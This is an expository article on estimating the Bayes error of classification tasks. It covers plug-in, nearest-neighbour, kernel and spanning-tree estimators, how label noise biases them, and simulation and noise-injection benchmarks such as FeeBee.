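# Estimating the Bayes error of a classification task, and how label noise biases the estimate

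## What the Bayes error is and what it depends on

The Bayes error of a classification task is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on it. A classifier is a rule that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's test results, and outputs one of a fixed set of classes. When the input does not determine the class, even the best rule makes mistakes. For example, two patients can have identical test results although only one has the disease. A rule that uses only the results must give both patients the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. More training data and larger models can bring a classifier's error rate closer to the Bayes error, but not below it.

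The Bayes error varies a good deal between tasks. In *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) contrast handwritten digits, where one network reached a test error of 0.21% on the MNIST collection, with medical images, where even technologists can disagree about the correct label. Researchers cannot calculate the Bayes error directly from real data, because it depends on probabilities that the data do not contain. They have to estimate it, and much of the difficulty comes from the labels they use.

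### From the posterior to the formula

Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and write X for the input and Y for its label. The posterior, η(x), is the probability that Y = 1 given that X = x. A classifier that outputs 1 at x is wrong with probability 1 − η(x), and one that outputs 0 is wrong with probability η(x). Tossing a coin to decide between the two outputs gives a weighted average of those numbers, so it never beats the smaller one. The Bayes classifier achieves the smaller one everywhere, by outputting 1 where η(x) is at least 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. Averaging its error over all inputs gives

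Bayes error = E[min(η(X), 1 − η(X))],

where E stands for the average over the distribution of inputs. The value is 0 when every input settles its class and 1/2 when every posterior is 1/2.

With more than two classes, the best classifier outputs the class with the largest posterior and is wrong whenever the label is any other class. Jeong, Cardone and Dytso therefore write the Bayes error as E[1 − max posterior] in *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification*. For M classes it ranges from 0 to 1 − 1/M, so a ten-class task can have a Bayes error as high as 90%.

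A made-up task with three kinds of input shows the two-class formula at work, and later sections return to it.

| Share of inputs | Posterior η | Best output | Error on these inputs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.5 | either | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The contributions add up to a Bayes error of 0.185, or 18.5%. More than half of it comes from the 20% of inputs for which the two labels are equally likely.

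Departing from the Bayes classifier at an input x adds |2η(x) − 1| to the error there. This adds nothing on the coin-toss inputs, but outputting 1 on the 30% group adds 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points, to the total error. Finding the Bayes classifier requires knowing only which side of 1/2 each posterior lies on, whereas the Bayes error depends on the posteriors' actual values. A classifier can therefore make optimal decisions even when its probabilities are badly off, and those probabilities can then give a poor estimate of the Bayes error.

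If the Bayes error is 18.5% and the current classifier has a true error rate of 19%, only half a point is left to gain, and further tuning is mostly wasted effort. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (BER is the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates within each class), describe this as distinguishing irreducible error from a deficiency of the model. A customer who wants 90% accuracy from the same inputs can give up before training anything, because no classifier can reach it. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, built a system called Snoopy to assess whether a target accuracy is achievable, after seeing users of automated machine-learning tools pursue accuracies that their noisy data ruled out.

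Finally, a test error of 12% would need an explanation, most likely that the test data leaked into training. Smaller differences can arise by chance, since on a test set of 1,000 inputs, a classifier whose true error rate is 18.5% will quite often have a test error about one percentage point above or below that.

The Bayes error is the lowest error achievable by classifiers that can use any rule. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest error achievable by classifiers that must also treat two demographic groups alike, for instance by having nearly equal true positive rates in both. This error can never be below the Bayes error, because the constraint only rules out classifiers.

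### The value belongs to a distribution

The Bayes error of 18.5% is specific to one distribution of inputs and labels, and it changes with the mix of inputs. A population drawn entirely from the first group would have a Bayes error of 5%, and one drawn entirely from the third would have 50%.

The Bayes error also depends on what the inputs record. It is often called *irreducible*, which is slightly misleading because adding a feature can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example in which two classes overlap on one feature but separate completely once a second is available. If a new measurement split the coin-toss group in the made-up task into two halves with posteriors 0.9 and 0.1, that group's contribution would drop from 0.10 to 0.02, and the Bayes error of the whole task would drop to 10.5%.

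An informative feature doesn't always lower the Bayes error. Suppose another measurement splits the first group, so that nine tenths of it have posterior 1 and the remaining tenth have posterior 0.5. The average is still 0.95, and the contribution is still 0.025, because outputting 1 was already the best choice on both parts. An extra feature lowers the Bayes error only where it puts some inputs on the other side of 1/2 from the rest of their group. The split also makes one tenth of the group harder to classify. *JUCAL* (2026) notes more generally that useful features reduce uncertainty on average but can raise it in particular cases. Its example is a sale that looks almost impossible until one learns that the location is a Park Avenue penthouse, which may move the probability closer to one half.

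Discarding information about the inputs can raise the Bayes error. Renggli and colleagues point out that a deterministic transformation of the inputs, such as compressing an image into a short list of numbers, can never lower it. At the extreme, a classifier with no input could do no better than always output the more common class. In the made-up task, 63.5% of labels are 1, so its error would be 36.5%.

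The Bayes error depends on how the labels were produced as well as on the inputs. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how this was done for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its makers searched the internet for class names, shrank the resulting pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, and then had people remove the mislabelled ones. For CIFAR-10H, a later relabelling of the test images, other people looked at the shrunken pictures and chose a class, with 47 to 63 answers per picture. These labels are guesses at blurred thumbnails, whereas the original ones began as search terms attached to sharp photographs. Each labelling process therefore has its own posterior, and hence its own Bayes error, for the same pictures.

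### Estimating the value from labels

A hard label is a single class assigned to an input, with no indication of uncertainty. Most data sets have one hard label per input. A soft label is a probability meant to equal the input's posterior, or a set of probabilities if there are more than two classes.

Estimating the Bayes error would be easy if exact soft labels were available. Ishida and colleagues average min(c, 1 − c) over the soft labels c of a random sample of inputs. This requires neither a trained classifier nor the inputs themselves, so a hospital could supply its doctors' confidence in their diagnoses without sharing patients' records. The method is a plug-in estimator, which puts estimated posteriors into the formula for the Bayes error as if they were the true ones.

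The bias of an estimator is the difference between its average value, over repeated samples, and the quantity it estimates. A consistent estimator converges to the true value as the sample grows. An estimator can be biased at every sample size and still be consistent, provided the bias shrinks to zero. With exact soft labels, the plug-in estimator is unbiased and consistent. Ishida and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) of the true Bayes error for a sample of n inputs. For 10,000 soft labels and 95% confidence, this bound is about 0.7 percentage points.

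In practice, exact soft labels are unavailable, so the estimate relies on a neural network's outputs, a person's stated confidence, or vote shares (the fraction of an input's hard labels that match a given class). Averaging over more inputs reduces random error but doesn't correct distortion in the soft labels, so with distorted labels the estimate converges to a wrong value.

### Two effects of label noise

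Label noise means errors in labels relative to a stated labelling process. It can affect an estimate of the Bayes error by two routes.

By the first route, noise changes the quantity under estimation. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, keep two tasks apart, predicting the true label and predicting the noisy one. Let ρ₁ be the probability that a true 1 goes down as a 0, and ρ₀ the probability that a true 0 goes down as a 1. The posterior of the noisy label is then

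η̃(x) = η(x)(1 − ρ₁) + (1 − η(x))ρ₀.

Cannings and colleagues also let the two rates vary with x. When both rates equal the same ρ, the distance of each posterior from 1/2 shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ρ. As *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows, no posterior crosses 1/2 as long as ρ is below 1/2. The Bayes classifier therefore stays the same, but its error against the noisy labels rises. In the made-up task, flipping 10% of the labels at random moves the posteriors from 0.95, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.86, 0.26 and 0.5, and raises the Bayes error from 18.5% to 24.8%.

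A simulation by Cannings and colleagues shows how much the Bayes error can differ between clean and noisy labels. They drew points from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, flipped 30% of the training labels, and tested against clean labels. The Bayes error for the clean labels was 7.0%. With enough data, nearest neighbours and support vector machines still came close to it, as the theory predicts. If the test labels had contained the same 30% of flips, the lowest possible error would have been 32.8% (0.93 × 0.3 + 0.07 × 0.7), even though the classifier would have been equally good.

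Noise that affects some classes more than others need not raise the Bayes error. Renggli and colleagues work out the change for noise that depends only on the true class and leaves each input's most probable label in place. The error rises with the share of labels that noise moves out of the most probable class and falls with the share it moves in. Noise strong enough to change the most probable label can lower the Bayes error while making the optimal rule a poor predictor of the true labels. If labellers in the made-up task recorded 80% of the true 0s as 1s, the posteriors would become 0.99, 0.84 and 0.9 and the Bayes error would fall to 7.3%. The rule that attains this error always outputs 1 and is wrong about the true label on 36.5% of inputs.

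In the second route, the quantity being estimated stays the same, but the estimated posteriors change. Ishida and colleagues prove that even errors that average to zero at each input can bias the estimate, because the minimum in the formula is not linear. Suppose the coin-toss inputs receive soft labels of 0.3 and 0.7 equally often. The labels average to the correct value of 0.5, but each contributes an error of 0.3, so the estimate for the whole task is 14.5%.

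Systematic distortion can cause larger errors, in either direction. Khandale (2026), in *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy*, studies temperature scaling, a routine adjustment to the probabilities of a neural network. The network computes a score for each input, positive for class 1 and negative for class 0, and a standard function converts the score into a probability. Temperature scaling first divides the score by a positive number T. This preserves the score's sign, so the decisions and the test error don't change. But the probabilities move towards 1/2 if T is above 1, and towards 0 and 1 if T is below 1. Khandale proves that, unless some scores are exactly zero, a suitable T makes the plug-in estimate equal any chosen value between 0 and 1/2.

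Khandale varied the temperature T from 0.25 to 5 on eight two-class tasks made from standard image collections. On the task of telling animals from artifacts in CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error ranged from 0.15% to 19%, while the test error stayed at 1.45%. On each of the eight tasks, the largest estimate was between 56 and 980 times the smallest. Those ratios are partly due to extreme temperatures, since the best-calibrated values were near 1.25. But estimates also differed between more defensible choices. On the animals task, the estimate was 1.7% from a single network at its best-fitting temperature, 2.0% from five networks together, and 1.2% from the CIFAR-10H vote shares.

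Applying a temperature of 2 to the true posteriors of the made-up task puts the two routes side by side.

| Share of inputs | True posterior | Posterior after 10% random flips | True posterior distorted by T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the formula | 18.5% | 24.8% | 29.3% |

The 24.8% is a real Bayes error, and no classifier scored against the flipped labels can beat it on average. Someone who knows the flip rate can calculate the original 18.5% from it. The 29.3% is a wrong estimate of a Bayes error that is still 18.5%, because the inputs and labels haven't changed. Only correcting the probabilities will fix the estimate.

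With real labels, it is not always obvious which route applies, and the answer can depend on the task. If the task is to predict how people label the shrunken pictures, the CIFAR-10H vote shares estimate the right posterior, with some error because the number of voters is limited. If the task is to predict the original CIFAR-10 labels, the same vote shares are what Ushio and colleagues call corrupted soft labels, which are distorted versions of the true posterior, and recruiting more voters would not remove the distortion.

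## Estimating from inputs and single labels: nearest neighbours, densities and divergences

Without soft labels, an estimator can infer the posterior at one input only from the hard labels of nearby inputs, and it becomes inaccurate when the nearest ones are too far away. Researchers have built such estimators from nearest neighbours, models of each class's input density, and divergences, which measure how much two distributions differ.

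### The nearest-neighbour bound

The nearest-neighbour rule classifies an input by copying the label of the closest input in the training data. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that, with unlimited data, the rule's error rate gives a lower and an upper bound on the Bayes error.

Take an input x with posterior η(x). As the training set grows, the nearest neighbour of x gets closer, and the posterior there approaches η(x). In the limit, the label of x and the copied label behave like two independent tosses of the same coin, which comes up 1 with probability η(x). The rule makes a mistake when the tosses differ. That happens with probability η(1 − η) for a 1 followed by a 0, and the same again for a 0 followed by a 1. Averaged over inputs, the limiting error rate is

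R = E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))].

Now write β for the Bayes error and m(x) for the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), so that β = E[m(X)] and R = E[2m(X)(1 − m(X))]. Since m is at most 1/2, the factor 2(1 − m) is at least 1, and R cannot be smaller than β. In the other direction, R equals 2E[m] − 2E[m²], and the average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so R is at most 2β − 2β². Together,

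β ≤ R ≤ 2β(1 − β).

In the made-up task, the three groups contribute 0.0475, 0.096 and 0.10 to R, so R is 24.35%. This lies between the Bayes error of 18.5% and the upper limit of 30.2%.

Cover and Hart assumed that the inputs have a density and that both the density and the posterior are continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the same result for every distribution of inputs with a fixed number of numerical features. He also showed how to use exact duplicates. If the made-up task had only three distinct inputs, each occurring many times, a majority vote among an input's duplicates would reduce the error to 18.5%.

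In practice one measures R and wants to know β. R itself is an upper bound. Solving the right-hand inequality for β gives a lower one:

β ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2R))/2.

For R = 24.35% the lower bound is 14.2%, so even with unlimited data from the made-up task, we could conclude from R only that the Bayes error lies between 14.2% and 24.35%. The range cannot be narrower, because tasks with the same R can have either value. The Bayes error would be 14.2% if every input had a 14.2% chance of carrying the less likely label, and 24.35% if both labels were equally likely for 48.7% of inputs and the rest had certain labels.

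With M classes, the two labels agree with probability equal to the sum of the squared posteriors, and R is one minus the average of that sum. The inequality becomes

β ≤ R ≤ β(2 − Mβ/(M − 1)),

and its inversion is

β ≥ ((M − 1)/M) × (1 − √(1 − MR/(M − 1))).

For ten classes and R = 20%, the lower bound is 10.6%.

The β in these formulas depends on the process that produced the hard labels. Flipping 10% of the labels in the made-up task at random raises R to 33.6%, and the range becomes 21.4% to 33.6%. This range contains 24.8%, the Bayes error for the flipped labels, but not 18.5%, the Bayes error for the clean labels.

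### More neighbours and more features

The k-nearest-neighbour rule takes a majority vote among the k closest inputs, which reduces the effect of randomness in any one label. Devroye's *On the Asymptotic Probability of Error in Nonparametric Discrimination* (1981) shows that, for odd k ≥ 5, the rule's limiting error is at most (1 + aₖ)β, where β is the Bayes error and aₖ has an explicit formula. The limiting error is therefore at most 9.4% above the Bayes error in relative terms for k = 25, and at most 3.8% for k = 101.

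To turn the rule into an estimator, one compares each input's label with the majority label of its k nearest neighbours among the other inputs. The share of mismatches is the upper estimate. Dividing it by 1 + 1/√k gives a commonly used lower estimate for k above 2, and the square-root formula gives one for k = 1. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a benchmark with exactly known probabilities, uses half of each sample to classify the other half, with k = 1 and k = 5. It warns that the resulting bounds hold for average error in the limit and are not confidence intervals for a finite sample.

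*Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) describes another version, a plug-in estimator that takes the fraction of an input's k nearest neighbours in each class as the posterior. If an input counts as one of its own neighbours, the estimated Bayes error is too low. With k = 1, it would be zero on any data set without duplicates.

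With a finite sample, choosing k is a compromise, because a small k makes the vote noisy and a large k includes more distant neighbours, where the posterior may be different. The estimator is consistent if k grows without limit while the ratio of k to the sample size tends to zero. At any given sample size, though, votes from distant inputs usually add mistakes and push the upper estimate above its limiting value.

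Adding features makes this much worse. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a cube, and the neighbours of an input are the 1% of points in a smaller cube around it. With two features, the smaller cube spans 10% of each feature's range. With 20 features it spans 79%, so many of the neighbours are far from the input.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), which is about altering data so that models cannot learn from them, has a formula for the cost. Its plug-in estimator averages the labels around each input over a neighbourhood of width σ. On two overlapping truncated bell curves it gave 0.1426, against an exact value of 0.1427. For n inputs with d features, the proven bound on the error is, apart from constants,

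σ² + 1/√(nσᵈ).

The first term grows when the neighbourhood is too wide, and the second grows when it contains too few inputs. With the best choice of σ, the bound shrinks like n to the power −2/(d + 4). Halving the bound takes 8 times as many inputs when there are two features and 4,096 times as many when there are 20.

### Kernel densities

Kernel density estimators model the two classes separately. The estimator places a small bell-shaped bump on every training input of class 1 and averages the bumps, which gives an estimated density f₁. It does the same for class 0 to get f₀. If p₁ and p₀ are the shares of the two classes in the data, Bayes' rule gives the posterior as

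η(x) = p₁f₁(x) / (p₁f₁(x) + p₀f₀(x)).

These posteriors then give a plug-in estimate of the Bayes error.

Very wide bumps blur the classes together and make the task look harder than it is. Narrow bumps make it look easier than it is, because each input sits at the peak of its own bump, which counts towards that input's class.

With many features, almost any reasonable width is narrow. Two random points from a bell-shaped cluster with standard deviation 1 in each of 20 features typically lie at a squared distance of about 40. With a bump width of 0.5, a point at that distance adds about e⁻⁸⁰ times as much to the density as the input's own bump. Even thousands of such points make no difference, so every input looks certain to belong to its recorded class, and the estimated Bayes error falls towards zero.

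### Divergences and spanning trees

A divergence estimator measures how much the two classes overlap without first estimating their densities. The best known in this field uses the Henze–Penrose divergence, which is 0 when the two classes have the same density and 1 when they don't overlap at all. It is a rescaled version of

u = E[(2η(X) − 1)²],

and it bounds the Bayes error by

(1 − √u)/2 ≤ β ≤ (1 − u)/2.

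These are the nearest-neighbour bounds in another notation. Because (2η − 1)² = 1 − 4η(1 − η), u = 1 − 2R. Substituting this gives an upper bound of R and a lower bound of (1 − √(1 − 2R))/2. In the made-up task, u is 0.513 and the range is again 14.2% to 24.35%.

The difference is in the estimation step, which *Fast Meta-Learning for Adaptive Hierarchical Classifier Design* (2017) explains. The estimator first joins the inputs with straight lines so that every input is connected to every other, directly or through other inputs, and the total length is as small as possible. This network is the minimal spanning tree, which has n − 1 lines for n inputs. The estimator then counts the lines whose ends have different labels. Each line joins inputs that are close together, so the labels at its ends again behave like two tosses of one coin, and the share of lines with mixed labels tends to R as the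 amount of data grows without limit.

In *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (2018), Sekeh, Oselio and Hero extended the method to many classes. Earlier work built a separate tree for each pair of classes (4,950 trees for 100 classes) and summed the results into a bound that loosens as the number of classes grows. Their generalized Henze–Penrose estimator builds one tree over all the data and counts its mixed lines. Its limiting upper bound is the multi-class R, and its lower bound is the inversion already given. Sekeh, Oselio and Hero prove that for three or more classes these bounds are at least as tight as the pairwise ones and as an older pair based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

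The tree method is convenient because it has no bandwidth or number of neighbours to choose. But when there are many features, the lines get long, and the labels at their ends then come from different posteriors. *A Dimension-Independent discriminant between distributions* (2018) proposes pairing the inputs so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, then counting the pairs whose labels differ. It describes this method as dimension-independent, unlike the tree. But pairing the inputs differently does not bring them closer together, so it is hard to see how the method could remove the error caused by the distance between them.

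Sekeh, Noshad and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds*, derive a bound on how fast the tree-based estimate converges to the true divergence. But even the true divergence gives only a range for the Bayes error. In the made-up task, a consistent estimator of the upper bound would converge to 24.35%, which is 5.85 percentage points above the Bayes error.

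### No guaranteed rate

For every estimator of the Bayes error, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy depends on the distribution. In *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) consider any sequence of estimators, one for each sample size n, and any sequence of positive numbers aₙ that converges to zero, however slowly. They prove that there is a distribution for which the average absolute error of the estimate is at least aₙ for infinitely many n. The inputs in the theorem are whole numbers, so the result doesn't depend on high dimension.

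The difficulty already appears in a task with a trillion equally common inputs and a sample of 1,000, which will almost certainly contain no repeats. In one version, one coin toss per input fixes its label permanently, so the Bayes error is 0. In the other, a new coin toss decides the label every time an input appears, so the Bayes error is 50%. In both versions, the sample consists of 1,000 different inputs with random-looking labels, and nothing in it distinguishes the two. An estimate of 25% is off by 25 percentage points in both versions, and any other estimate is further off in one of them. The theorem relies on the same kind of ambiguity, but it needs a single distribution on which the estimator does badly at infinitely many sample sizes, which is harder to construct.

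Consistent estimators still exist. They converge to the Bayes error for any fixed distribution, but nobody can say in advance how many samples they will need. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996), in *Slow Rates of Convergence*, show similarly that some classification rules approach the Bayes error on every distribution, but none does so at a specified rate.

A guarantee requires an assumption about the distribution. *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy* (2013) assumes Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast the probabilities can change between nearby inputs. Under this assumption, it proves that the estimation error for N samples is, with high probability, of order N to the power −1/4, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error at that rate takes about 16 times as many samples. The assumption rules out the fixed-label version of the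 trillion-input task, where the posterior jumps between 0 and 1 from one input to the next. It cannot be confirmed from a real sample without repeated inputs.

The theorem also affects how to read *An Efficient Bayes Error Rate Estimation Method* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which proves that BN-BER, an existing estimator already shown to be consistent, is also unbiased. BN-BER cannot be unbiased for every distribution at a fixed sample size. Suppose a task has one possible input, with posterior η. The average of any estimator over samples of n hard labels is then a polynomial in η. Because the Bayes error min(η, 1 − η) has a corner at η = 1/2 and polynomials are smooth, no polynomial equals it for every η. The proof must therefore rely on some restriction on the distribution or on a large-sample approximation.

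Chen and colleagues also speed up BN-BER, which takes time and memory proportional to n². Their version first groups the inputs by hierarchical k-means clustering, which repeatedly splits the data into clusters of similar inputs, and then searches for approximate nearest neighbours. This reduces both time and memory to the order of n(log₂ n)². For a million inputs, n² is about 2,500 times n(log₂ n)², although the actual saving also depends on constants that these expressions leave out. Chen and colleagues report that the method is effective and efficient on many synthetic and benchmark data sets. A faster method makes it practical to use larger samples, but it doesn't change how many samples a task needs.

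### Test data with a known Bayes error

Checking an estimator requires data whose Bayes error is known, and for a long time that meant simple artificial data. Renggli and colleagues complain that these tests mostly used bell-shaped distributions with few features, and that researchers could usually find settings that made an estimator give the right value because they already knew it.

Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, made more realistic test data by training a normalizing flow, a generative model that turns random points from a simple distribution into images through a reversible transformation. In their flows, each class starts as a bell-shaped cloud of points with its own centre, and all the clouds have the same shape.

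The Bayes error of the generated images can then be computed from the clouds. Transforming the inputs can never lower the Bayes error, as the previous section explained, and the flow is reversible, so the images and the clouds have exactly the same Bayes error. For two equally common classes whose centres are Δ standard deviations apart, it is 1 − Φ(Δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For more classes, Theisen and colleagues used a numerical integration method that remained accurate with 784 features.

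They could also set the difficulty. Multiplying the width of every cloud by a factor τ, which they call the temperature, makes the clouds overlap more and raises the Bayes error. With Δ = 2, for example, it is 15.9% at τ = 1 and 30.9% at τ = 2. (Unlike temperature scaling, this changes the data themselves.)

Theisen and colleagues trained flows on seven families of small images, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They generated synthetic versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST at several temperatures, each with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, and trained standard networks on them. In some cases, but not all, the networks' error came very close to the known Bayes error. The researchers also used the flows to rank the original data sets by difficulty. This is riskier because the computed Bayes error is exact for the flow but applies to the real images only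 as far as the flow imitates them.

The imitation fails for label noise in particular. When the two classes are equally common and their clouds have the same shape, Δ alone determines the whole distribution of posteriors, and some posteriors always come arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. Flipping 10% of the labels at random puts every posterior between 0.1 and 0.9, which no choice of Δ can reproduce.

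### The 2025 simulation study

In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) asked whether any of these estimators is accurate enough for engineers with limited data. They work on fault detection in machinery, where sensor readings often form curved bands instead of round clusters. They wanted the middle 95% of an estimator's errors to span less than 5 percentage points, using at most 2,000 samples per class and preferably fewer than 1,000.

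They used four artificial two-class tasks:

- one bell-shaped cluster against another, with 2 to 30 features
- three clusters in a row against two clusters in the gaps between them, with 2 to 20 features
- three clusters against a spherical shell, with 2 to 14 features
- a bull's-eye, in which one class forms the centre and an outer shell and the other forms a shell in between, with 2 to 12 features.

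Every feature helped separate the classes. Sample sizes ran from 500 to 2,500 per class in steps of 500. For each combination of task, features and sample size, Wheat and colleagues ran more than 2,500 simulations, with true Bayes errors spread evenly between 1% and 49%. They computed each true value by applying the Bayes classifier to about a million points.

Wheat and colleagues tried every odd k from 1 to 199 for the nearest-neighbour estimator and kept the one with the lowest error. They tested the estimator's upper estimate, its lower estimate and the midpoint of the two as if each were a direct estimate of the Bayes error, and did the same for the generalized Henze–Penrose tree. They also tested kernel density estimators with five kernel widths. For comparison, they included the naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each class.

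The table gives the most accurate method, excluding naive Bayes, for 2,500 samples per class, and the range that contains the middle 95% of its errors. Errors are in percentage points, and a positive error means the estimate was too high.

| Task | 2 features | 4 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster against cluster | −1.2 to +1.3 (neighbours, upper) | −1.1 to +1.6 (neighbours, upper) | −2.6 to +2.3 (neighbours, midpoint) |
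| Three clusters against two | −1.2 to +1.3 (neighbours, upper) | −0.9 to +1.8 (neighbours, upper) | −2.6 to +2.7 (neighbours, midpoint) |
| Clusters against shell | −1.2 to +1.4 (neighbours, upper) | −1.0 to +1.7 (neighbours, upper) | −3.3 to +3.0 (tree, lower) |
| Bull's-eye | −1.0 to +1.6 (neighbours, upper) | −3.0 to +1.8 (neighbours, midpoint) | −6.3 to +5.8 (neighbours, lower) |

Nearest neighbours did best overall, which surprised Wheat and colleagues because the method is so simple. But as features are added, the best version changes from the upper estimate to the midpoint and then often to the lower estimate. This is probably because distant neighbours inflate the upper estimate, and the lower formula happens to cancel part of the inflation. Someone with real data can't tell which version is best without knowing the true Bayes error, so they can't count on results as good as those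 in the table.

The direction of the errors is clearest with many features. On the task with three clusters against two, with 20 features and 1,000 samples per class, the upper nearest-neighbour estimate ranged from 0.3 points too low to 10.4 too high, and the upper tree estimate was between 1.9 and 17.9 points too high. The lower estimates were less one-sided. The nearest-neighbour version ranged from 9.6 points too low to 5.0 too high, and the tree version from 4.2 too low to 6.7 too high, so the tree's "lower bound" was often above the Bayes error.

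Kernel densities failed in the opposite direction. On the same task with 2 features and 2,500 samples per class, the best bump width gave a root mean squared error of 1.6 points. With 10 features, the error was 28 points. An estimator that always returned zero would have done about as badly, and one that always returned 25% would have had an error of only 14 points.

Wheat and colleagues designed an estimator, CLAKDE, to fix this. It leaves out each point's own bump when computing the density at that point, and it adapts the widths of the bumps to the data. It then computes J, the average density of each class at the other class's points divided by the average density of each class at its own points. The estimate is J/2, which is 50% for identical classes and 0 for classes that don't overlap. With 10 features and 2,500 samples per class, CLAKDE reduced the typical error from 28 percentage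 points to 5.3.

With 2 features, however, CLAKDE's typical error rose from 4.6 points with 500 samples per class to 5.7 points with more data, because J/2 measures overlap on a different scale from the Bayes error. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1 whose centres are 1 apart, J/2 is 38.9% even with perfectly known densities, while the Bayes error is 30.9%. Averaging CLAKDE with the lower tree estimate was the most accurate method in some cases with many features and few samples, all on the task with clusters against a shell, but it never met the 5-point target.

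Most of the other estimators also had a bias that varied with the true Bayes error. How it varied depended on the task, the number of features and the sample size, so no single correction would work in all cases. Knowing more about the data helped a good deal. For example, naive Bayes met the target with 1,000 samples per class for up to 10 features on the cluster-against-cluster task, where its assumption of independent features is correct.

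Some estimation error is unavoidable at these sample sizes. With 1,000 samples per class, even the Bayes classifier's observed error rate ranged from about 1.9 points below the true Bayes error to 1.7 points above it, because some samples are easier than others.

Wheat and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 samples per class for 2 features, 2,000 for 3 features and 2,500 for 4 features. These numbers come from the bull's-eye data, and rounder classes need fewer samples. With more than 4 features, they advise simplifying the data and removing features before estimating, although removing an informative feature can raise the Bayes error itself. Real data sets often contain redundant features, so the effective number of features may be smaller than the number of columns.

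In all four tasks the classes overlapped at their edges. Wheat and colleagues chose this overlap over flipped labels because it resembled their sensor data. They point out that flipped labels can produce the same Bayes error with a different arrangement of points, which may affect the estimators differently. They did not test their sample sizes on data with wrong labels scattered throughout both classes.

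## Adding known label noise to real data sets

Researchers who don't know the Bayes error of a real data set can still add noise to its labels and calculate how much the Bayes error should rise. A good estimator's output should then rise by the same amount. Renggli and colleagues used this idea to build FeeBee, a framework for comparing estimators on real images and texts.

### How random labels change the Bayes error

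With probability ρ, FeeBee replaces each label with one drawn at random from the C classes, all equally likely. The draw can return the original class, so with two classes ρ = 0.2 flips only 10% of the labels. Let R be the Bayes error for the labels as the data set records them, including any mistakes they already contain. After the replacement, the Bayes error is

R + ρ(1 − 1/C − R).

To prove this, take an input x and write ηᵧ(x) for the posterior of class y. The new label is the old one with probability 1 − ρ and a random one with probability ρ, so the new posterior of class y is

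(1 − ρ)ηᵧ(x) + ρ/C.

This multiplies every class's posterior by 1 − ρ and then adds ρ/C, so the most probable class stays the most probable and the best classifier doesn't change. The average of the largest posterior was 1 − R and is now (1 − ρ)(1 − R) + ρ/C. Subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

The Bayes error increases linearly with ρ, from R at ρ = 0 to 1 − 1/C, the error of random guessing, at ρ = 1. In the made-up task, ρ = 0.2 raises it from 18.5% to 18.5% + 0.2 × 31.5% = 24.8%, matching the earlier group-by-group calculation.

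### Scoring an estimator

R is unknown, but it lies between 0 and s, the error rate of the best classifier anyone has reported for the data set. Putting these two values into the formula gives a lower and an upper bound on the Bayes error at each noise level:

ρ(1 − 1/C) and s + ρ(1 − 1/C − s).

The gap between the bounds is s(1 − ρ), so it shrinks as the noise increases. Suppose the best known classifier for the made-up task has an error rate of 19%, and some estimator is always 5 percentage points too low. On the original labels it returns 13.5%, which is between 0 and 19%, so the bounds don't reveal the bias. At ρ = 0.8 the Bayes error is 43.7% and the bounds are 40% and 43.8%. The estimator returns 38.7%, which is below the lower bound. As Ushio and colleagues point out, any constant bias will push the estimate outside the bounds once there is enough noise.

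To compute the score, Renggli and colleagues plot the estimates against ρ, measure the area by which they fall below the lower bound or rise above the upper one, and multiply it by 2C/(C − 1). A perfect estimator scores 0. An estimator that always returns zero scores 1, and one that always returns the error of random guessing scores almost 1 if s is small. Many estimators produce a lower and an upper estimate, which are scored separately. If an estimator produces a single number, that number counts as both.

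As a baseline, an estimator that ignored the data and always returned half the error of random guessing would score between 0.44 and 0.50 on five of the six data sets in the study.

### Seven estimators on six data sets

The image data sets are MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. The text data sets are IMDB, SST2 and Yelp. IMDB has film reviews and SST2 has sentences from film reviews, both labelled positive or negative. Yelp has reviews of businesses, labelled with one to five stars. Renggli and colleagues changed the labels in both the training and the test data, using 11 noise levels from 0 to 1. They repeated each run ten times, or five times for Yelp.

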